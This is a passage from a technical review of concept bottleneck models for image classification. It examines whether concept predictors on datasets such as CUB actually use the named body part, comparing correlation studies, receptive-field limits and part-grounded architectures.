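Encouragingly, the predictors also worked despite heavy repetition in the training data. In the poker version, the straight flushes in 1,166 training pictures used only 48 different sets of cards, and the maps still highlighted the right cards. The combinations don't have to be fully independent, as long as each card appears with enough different cards.

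The results for chest x-rays were less clear. In Furby and colleagues' class-level version, every x-ray with any findings had the same list of three, four or five concepts. The maps for those concepts looked alike, as expected when their labels never differ. With the original labels for each x-ray, the maps differed between concepts. But on average, no concept had more than about 40% of its positive relevance inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. For some concepts, such as lung opacity, the class-level version did better. The original labels are unreliable, since a program extracted them from written reports and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present.

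### What happens when two shapes usually appear together

The card comparison was between varied hands and fixed ones. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied the range in between in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They generated scenes with two to four objects drawn from six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). They varied the correlation between these two shapes in training from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always present or absent together), then tested the predictors on new scenes in which the two were uncorrelated.

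The torus predictor stayed accurate throughout. The icosphere predictor was accurate until the correlation reached about 0.9, then got worse. With less training data, it began to fail at lower correlations. This makes sense, because the network needs scenes with only one of the shapes to learn to tell them apart, and a smaller training set has fewer of those.

At a correlation of 1, accuracy on the uncorrelated scenes was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The icosphere predictor had probably learned to detect the torus instead, which would explain why its accuracy was below 50%. If scenes hold two, three or four different shapes equally often, a scene with a torus is less likely to contain an icosphere than a scene without one. By a rough calculation, a predictor that answered "icosphere" whenever it found a torus would then be right about 44% of the time.

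The network seems to rely on whichever shape is easier to recognise. Heidemann and colleagues found that predictions for the torus and the cone usually stayed accurate, and they suggest that these shapes have more distinctive features. A similar effect may explain why networks so often use a bird's head to predict its other parts. The network doesn't always rely on just one shape, however. When the cube and the sphere always appeared together, accuracy fell to 66.1% for the cube and 78.4% for the sphere.

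Failures also affected shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, the network failed to learn the cube, and its accuracy on the cylinder fell to 80.7%. Heidemann and colleagues think that cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network never learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on the cylinder by 18 points but did not improve it on the cube.

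An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal this problem. One predictor, trained on half of the data with a correlation of 0.89, seemed accurate on test scenes with the same correlation as the training scenes. Three other checks each revealed the problem: removing the icosphere from the picture, finding where the saliency map peaked, and testing on scenes with only one of the two shapes.

Heidemann and colleagues also weighted scenes with only one of the pair more heavily in training. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. It cannot work at a correlation of exactly 1, because no scene then contains only one of the pair.

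### Birds that break the pattern

On CUB, Heidemann and colleagues found the highest correlations between concepts for the same colour on neighbouring or overlapping parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. For each pair of concepts, they compared photographs containing both or neither with photographs containing only one. If the predictor uses separate evidence for each part, it should be about equally accurate on both groups.

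For pairs of concepts with a strong positive correlation, the predictor was less accurate on birds with only one of the two concepts. For pairs with a strong negative correlation, it was more accurate on such birds. Both results suggest that predictors use one concept as evidence for another. However, only 119 of the roughly 5,100 testable pairs had a correlation above 0.6, and the most strongly correlated pairs often involve neighbouring parts, where a keypoint test would have difficulty detecting that a predictor used the wrong part.

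The comparison also can't detect whether a predictor infers concepts from the species. A predictor that recognises a species with a white belly and a dark tail will get both concepts right without using evidence from either part. A small gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that the predictor uses the right parts.

The gap can even point to the wrong concept. Heidemann and colleagues trained a predictor on German traffic signs, with the digits 1 and 2 among its concepts. On signs with only one of the two digits, accuracy fell for "2" but hardly changed for "1", which suggests that the predictor had learned "1" properly. But erasing the 1 from the pictures barely affected either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect more complicated correlations, involving other features of the signs, that comparing two concepts does not reveal.

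Raman and colleagues studied the same question by limiting how many combinations of concepts the network sees during training. They trained predictors on 25% to 100% of the combinations in CUB, COCO and their synthetic images with eight shapes. They measured locality intervention, which is how much a concept's score can change between two images with the same label for that concept. For the photographs, they computed it by comparing each image with others from the same dataset.

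More combinations made the scores steadier in all three datasets. With half the combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend large training sets with many combinations.

The advice is sensible, but this experiment supports it less well than the cards do. Dropping a combination also drops its images, so networks trained on fewer combinations also had less training data. On CUB with class-level labels, each species has one combination, so using half of the combinations leaves out about half of the species. A network will make more mistakes on species it wasn't trained on, and confident mistakes raise locality intervention whichever part of the image the network uses. Changing the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed would be a better test.

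Even training on all of CUB's concept combinations may not make a predictor rely on the annotated part. CUB has at most 200 combinations, one per species, and adding more photographs of the same species doesn't add any. Because each species has only one combination, an eye stripe that identifies the species will still predict the tail concepts.

### Shrinking what the network can see

If predictors infer concepts from the species, limiting them to small patches should make this harder, because many species are difficult to identify from one patch. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training concept predictors with different receptive fields on class-level labels. They then froze the concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. The classifier's accuracy shows how much information about the species the scores contain.

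| What each feature can take in | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 93% | 72% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 83% | 43% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 80% | 32% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 74% | 16% |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image lowers concept accuracy by about 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from beyond a local patch.

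For comparison, they trained classifiers on only the workers' answers for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. This is close to the 43% for 33-pixel patches, so they argue that the patch-limited model's scores carry roughly as much species information as the concepts themselves.

Part of the fall has a simpler explanation, which is that the more errors a list of predicted concepts has, the harder it is to tell which species it belongs to, whatever evidence the predictor used. ResNet50 gets about 5 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, while the predictors with the three patch sizes get about 11, 18 and 27 wrong. Conversely, a predictor that matched every class-level label would identify every species, because each species has its own list, even if it had found each concept on the right part. The amount of species information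 therefore does not prove whether a predictor used the right evidence.

The 37.5% is also an uncertain reference for these scores because it comes from noisy answers about individual photographs, while the scores in the table come from training on species lists. Saralajew and colleagues also trained the 33-pixel model on the workers' answers, which makes for a closer comparison, and its scores then gave 25%. They treat 37.5% as the middle of a loosely defined range that includes both 25% and 43%.

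With 9-pixel patches, concept accuracy is lower than if the model always answered "absent", although the AUC shows that the scores still contain some information. Locality achieved this way is of little use. Small patches also don't rule out a lookup, since the 33-pixel model put many of its peaks for body, wing and tail concepts on the head.

### Training on the species as well

The predictors in the table learned only from concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues also trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, so that errors in predicting species changed how it scored concepts. Accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

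By contrast, joint training slightly reduced the concept error in the original experiments by Koh and colleagues, from 3.4% to 3.1%. The difference may come from the receptive field. A network that takes in the whole image can recognise the species and use it to reproduce the concept labels, so the two goals support each other. A network limited to small patches may have to lose some accuracy on one goal to gain it on the other. The difference could equally come from how much weight each experiment gave to the concepts, and neither experiment separates these explanations.

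Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as an exact breakdown of causes. Replacing ResNet50 with a patch-limited network may change more than the receptive field, so the step from 72% to 43% is harder to interpret than the steps between patch sizes. They also did not test every combination of settings. They tried joint training in this set-up only with 33-pixel patches, so the comparison doesn't show how joint training would affect the concept scores of a network that takes in the whole bird.

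## Models built to read each concept from its part

Ordinary training does little to make a network predict a tail's colour from the tail itself, so several groups have designed models that tie each concept to a place in the image. They present these models as better CBMs, but the models are also useful as experiments. If a designer can move a model's attention from the wrong part to the right one without changing its accuracy, then accuracy is weak evidence of which part the model uses.

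### One attention query for each body part

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, by Dhanesh Ramachandram, comes closest to such an experiment, because it varies how much location training one model receives. The part-factorized CBM starts from DINOv3, a vision transformer whose weights stay frozen. DINOv3 divides a photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and computes a feature, here a list of 768 numbers, for each patch. The rest of the model then works in five steps:

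1. A small network called the foreground gate gives each patch a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be on the bird.
2. Twelve learned queries, one each for the beak, the wing, the tail and so on, give every patch an attention weight.
3. For each part, the model averages the patch features using these weights. The result is the part's *token*.
4. A fixed map assigns each of 293 attributes to one part, and the concept's score comes from that part's token alone. The other 19 attributes, which describe size and shape, use a separate query that covers the whole bird.
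5. A linear layer predicts the species from all 312 concept probabilities.

In step 2, the score of patch n for part p is

sₚₙ = match(p, n) + log(gateₙ) − dₚₙ² / (2σₚ²)

where match(p, n) measures how well the patch's feature fits the query, and dₚₙ is the distance, in patches, from the place where the part usually appears. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding log(gateₙ) has the same effect as multiplying the patch's weight by its gate value before the weights are rescaled, so a branch with a gate value of 0.01 has little influence. The width σₚ starts at 5 patches. At that width, a patch 10 patches from the usual place has its weight multiplied by about 0.14.

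The usual places start at the average keypoint positions in the training photographs. They don't show where a part such as the tail is in a particular photograph, so Ramachandram adds an *alignment loss*, which penalises the distance between the average position of a part's attention and that part's keypoint in the photograph.

Ramachandram argues that the queries need different starting places because the concept loss would otherwise be the same whichever query covered which part. But the fixed map gives the beak query and the tail query different concepts to predict, so swapping their places leaves the loss unchanged only if the beak's patches predict tail concepts as well as the tail's own patches do. If the argument is right, it is a reason to expect that training on concept labels alone won't put the queries in the right places.

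### Moving the attention with 27 photographs

The table shows Ramachandram's results from applying the alignment loss to increasing numbers of training photographs. A peak counts as correct if it is within one patch of the keypoint.

| Photographs with keypoints | Correct peaks | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
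| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

The model in the first row is about 2.5 points behind the fully supervised baseline's species accuracy of 88.95%, although according to the abstract, accuracy stays "within a point" of that baseline even with no keypoints. The claim holds with 27 or more photographs. The first row also still involves some keypoint information, because the model seems to start from average keypoint positions.

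The first few keypoints may have helped accuracy a little. After that, the share of correct peaks rose by almost 18 points while species accuracy rose by only 0.4.

The fully supervised baseline was trained with boxes around the birds and with all the keypoints, but without the term for each part's usual place. Only 36.4% of its peaks were correct, about half the share in the last row of the table. Yet its species accuracy was the same, and its concept AUC was slightly higher (76.3% against 75.7%). A user could not tell from species accuracy or concept AUC which model attends to the right parts.

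The baseline's low score partly reflects the strictness of the pointing test, which considers only the strongest patch. The average position of the baseline's attention was only about one patch from the keypoint, though an average can fall on the tail even if the attention is spread over patches on either side of it.

### A guarantee about tokens

With the fixed map, the model computes the score for "black wing" only from the wing token, so changing the beak token can't change that score. Ramachandram calls grounding a structural property of the model for this reason.

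However, the guarantee also holds for the model with only 8.0% correct peaks. In one example, that model's attention for the tail and belly drifts towards the head. The model then predicts "white tail" from the tail token alone, as guaranteed, but that token contains features from the head.

Even with the attention in the right place, pixels elsewhere can matter. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information in every layer, so the feature at the tail's position can include information from the head. Suppose the feature of a tail patch contains two numbers: t, the whiteness of the tail, and h, which the transformer has carried over from the head and which is 1 for white-tailed species and 0 for others. The tail query puts all its weight on this patch, and the concept layer computes the raw score as

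6h − 3

The probability of "white tail" is then 0.95 for a white-tailed species. Repainting the tail changes t but not this probability, while covering the head could lower it to 0.05. A pointing test would still count the prediction as a hit.

This example is invented, and DINOv3's features may mostly describe their own patches. To test this, one could cover the tail, rerun DINOv3, and compare the result with what happens when the head is covered. The paper reports no such test. Ramachandram computed the patch features once and stored them, so his evaluations never ran DINOv3 on an altered photograph.

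This gap also affects how to interpret the model's mistakes. For a lazuli bunting, the model's six most confident concepts were all blue attributes with a probability of 1.00, and all six disagreed with the labels. The attention was on the right plumage, so Ramachandram suggests that the labels don't match the bird's visible colours, which is plausible for a blue bird. He attributes other confident errors to the part of the model that judges colour, because the attention is in the right place. But these errors could also come from information about the species that reached the patch from elsewhere.

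Another experiment shows that the concept scores carry extra information about the species. Ramachandram trained a version in which species errors could not change the concept scores. Its species accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 89.0% for the jointly trained version, but its concept AUC was higher (77.9% against 75.7%). When he corrupted half the concepts at random, the jointly trained version kept nearly all its accuracy, while the other version lost nearly all of its own. The jointly trained version also had more correct peaks (70.8% against 64.2%), so the better-placed attention came with more leakage. The extra information could be fine detail from the named part or information from the rest of the bird, and the experiment can't separate the two.

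### Attention to a patch and dependence on its pixels

Experiments on other kinds of image classifier show that this is a practical problem. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, studied networks that classify birds by comparing image regions with learned prototypes. These networks show the user a box around the region that matched. The benchmark checks whether the match really depends on that box:

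1. Find the prototype with the strongest match in a CUB photograph and draw its box.
2. Search for small pixel changes outside the box that weaken the match.
3. Measure how far the match has weakened and how far the box has moved.

If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, neither would change. In one illustration, the match lost 75% of its strength even though every pixel inside the box stayed the same. This is an adversarial test and has the same limits as the search for locality leakage.

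As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues also propose running the network a second time during training, with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalising any difference between the similarity maps from the two runs. A part-factorized CBM could use a similar penalty.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares two places to apply a mask. *Late masking* lets the network process the whole image and then hides some of the resulting features. *Early masking* hides patches before the network processes them. In the paper's transformer, hidden patches get an attention weight of exactly zero in every layer, so they can't pass on any information.

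The test of early and late masking used Waterbirds, a dataset made from CUB. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the hardest test images, the backgrounds are swapped. With the true outlines of the birds as masks for both methods, early masking reached 97.2% accuracy on the hardest group and late masking 84.0%. The difference suggests that information about the background had spread into the features on the bird before late masking.

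This test covers backgrounds and two broad classes, so it doesn't measure how much a tail feature reveals about the head. It does show that choosing the right positions after the network has processed the whole image isn't enough to exclude information from the rest of the image. The part-factorized CBM also applies its mask late, and the mask is soft, since every patch keeps some weight.

### SL-CBM and maps without location labels

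*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces its own map for each concept. SL stands for "semantic locality". A pretrained network, usually CLIP, produces a feature for each image position and a summary of the whole image. One layer computes a value for every concept from each position's feature, and these values form the concept maps. The model also compares the image summary with each concept. A cross-attention module combines these comparisons with the maps to produce the concept scores, which go to a linear classifier.

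The training loss has up to four terms:

- a penalty for predicting the wrong class;
- a penalty for the difference between the predicted and labelled concepts;
- an entropy penalty, meant to keep the maps sparse;
- an optional contrastive penalty, which makes the concept scores of images from the same class similar. The main experiments leave it out.

None of these terms compares a map with the location of a part. As written, the entropy penalty seems to push each position towards a few concepts, but it would not prevent "tail" from being assigned to every position on the bird. The image summary also passes information from the whole image directly to the concept scores, so the design doesn't guarantee locality.

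Zhang and colleagues ran their main location test on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes, with outlines for 18 attributes. They compared the highlighted region with the true outline in three ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the total area the two cover. The Dice coefficient is similar but gives the shared area more weight. Compact IoU (C-IoU), their own measure, divides the shared area by the highlighted area alone.

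IoU, Dice and C-IoU can give very different results. If a horn covers 1,000 pixels and the map highlights 100 of them and nothing else, IoU is 10% and Dice is 18%, but C-IoU is 100%. A small map in the right place therefore scores high on C-IoU even if it misses most of the part.

The table compares SL-CBM with two earlier models that use the same type of image network. CSS is a CLIP-based CBM that Selvaraj and colleagues introduced in 2024. "Drop" is how much the class probability falls after dimming the image wherever the concept map is weak. A small drop is supposed to mean that the map highlights the parts of the image that matter for predicting the class.

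| Model | Concept accuracy | IoU | Dice | C-IoU | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 40.0% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| CSS | 85.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% | 39.3% | 7.3% |
| SL-CBM | 90.2% | 16.2% | 24.4% | 44.6% | 3.7% |

Zhang and colleagues write that SL-CBM beats the other methods on the measures that use outlines, but for concepts it leads only on C-IoU. CSS is slightly ahead on the other two. Even SL-CBM's C-IoU means that more than half of what its maps highlight lies outside the attribute's outline. The maps for the two older models also come from a different method, Grad-CAM. The comparison by Huang and colleagues has the same problem.

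The last column shows that tests that don't use outlines can mislead. The post-hoc CBM has by far the best drop even though its overlap is by far the worst. A map that covers nearly the whole image will do well on drop because it dims almost nothing.

On CUB, Zhang and colleagues report only tests of this kind. SL-CBM's drop is 4.2%, against 7.9% for the post-hoc CBM and 6.8% for CSS. It also does best on average gain, the measure they trust most, which is how much the class probability rises when the map is used to dim the image. But these tests measure only the class probability. If the map for "white tail" highlighted the head, it would keep the best evidence of the species and could easily score well. The paper doesn't check the maps directly against CUB's keypoints, although the dataset would have allowed it.

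SL-CBM was also the only one of the three models whose species predictions on CUB improved when the true concept values replaced its own. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to locality, but SL-CBM also predicted the concepts much more accurately (83.7%, against 69.4% and 59.2% for the other two). That accuracy could explain the improvement regardless of where in the image the model looked.

### Guiding the map with CLIP, then deleting the part

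The locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues uses concepts proposed by GPT-4o, a language model, instead of annotated ones. GPT-4o suggests concepts such as "black beak" and matches them to species. To find where each concept might be, Jeon and colleagues cut the photograph into overlapping patches, which are 56 pixels wide on CUB, and use CLIP to compare each patch with the concept's name. CLIP processes each patch separately, so the bird's head can't affect the result for a patch that shows only the tail.

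These comparisons guide one learned prototype per concept. A localisation loss then pulls the concept's influence map towards the positions that resemble its prototype. Although this guidance is local, the concept score still comes from features averaged over the whole image.

The influence map in this loss is essentially a Grad-CAM map, and the main location test also uses Grad-CAM, to check whether the highlighted area contains the part. On CUB, the locality-aware model passed this test for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% for a label-free CBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to decide which concepts are present. But VLG-CBM had the highest species accuracy of the three, at 76.5%, while the locality-aware model had 75.2%.

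The deletion test matters more because it measures concept scores and doesn't rely on a map. For each concept that GPT-4o labeled as present, Jeon and colleagues blacked out a box around its part and recorded how much of the concept's score remained.

| Model | Score left on CUB | Score left on skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 87.2% | 80.9% |
| Locality-aware CBM | 79.3% | 65.8% |

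The locality-aware model responds most to covering the part, both on CUB and on the other two datasets, which contain animals and cars. But it still keeps almost four fifths of its score on CUB when the part is covered. The test also has no control box over an unrelated part, so the model might just be more sensitive to black boxes. Its training also differed in another way, because Jeon and colleagues trained the whole network on the concepts, while the other two models learned only a linear layer on top of a finished network.

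They repeated the map tests with CUB's human-annotated concepts, and the locality-aware model again did best, at 75.8%. They report no deletion test for those concepts.

### Cutting the part out first

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses early masking. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, and a second network processes each part with everything else blacked out. The model compares each part with a set of prototype images and gives it the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. For photographs of faces, the parts are skin, hair, lips and nose, each with its own list of concepts.

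This gives the strongest guarantee in this group of models. Once the segmentation network has cut out the nose, pixels elsewhere can't affect the prediction of "pointy nose" from that cut-out, but they can still affect where the cut is made, because the segmentation network processes the whole face. Aniraj and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a network that selects regions learns to encode the class in the shape of its selection.

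The accuracy results hint at what the restriction costs. They use balanced accuracy for concepts, which counts "present" and "absent" labels equally.

| Dataset | What the model receives | Ordinary CBM | Prototype-grounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | separate digits | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Faces | four separate parts | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| CUB | the whole image | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The model loses accuracy only on faces, where concepts are hard to recognise and it has to work from separate parts. An ordinary CBM may get some of its accuracy there from the rest of the face. But Colamonaco and colleagues attribute the loss to the limited number of prototypes, which can't represent every variation. Training an ordinary CBM on the same cut-outs would help separate the two explanations.

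On CUB, these models treat the entire photograph as one part, so a "white tail" prediction can use any pixel and is no longer guaranteed to come from the tail. Their accuracy on birds therefore doesn't show that a model can predict bird concepts from separate parts. The reported evaluations also don't test where in the image the evidence lies, for birds or for faces.

### What each design guarantees and needs

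| Model | What the design guarantees | Location annotation for training | Evidence about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-factorized CBM | Each part concept uses only its part's token | Keypoints, on as few as 27 photographs | 70.4% of attention peaks correct with all keypoints; no pixel test |
| SL-CBM | Nothing about location | None | Mixed overlap results on RIVAL10; no test against bird parts |
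| Locality-aware CBM | Nothing about location | None, but relies on CLIP | Best of three in map and deletion tests on CUB; no control box |
| Prototype-grounded model, with parts | Pixels outside a cut-out don't reach the concept predictor | Part outlines or a ready-made segmentation network | Follows from the design once the cut is made; no separate test |

None of these models has passed a test on birds that compares hiding the named part with hiding another part. Such a test would be worthwhile even for a model with a hard guarantee, because the patch-limited network of Saralajew and colleagues often used the head to predict concepts about the body.

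A natural next step would be to combine two of these designs. The part-factorized model needs few keypoints to find the tail, and its attention could be used to select patches. A second network could then process only those patches, as in early masking. Some concepts might be harder to recognise this way, since a white patch without the bird around it could be a tail, a belly or snow. If both models had the same labels and similar networks, comparing their concept accuracy would show how much the rest of the image improves the original model's accuracy.
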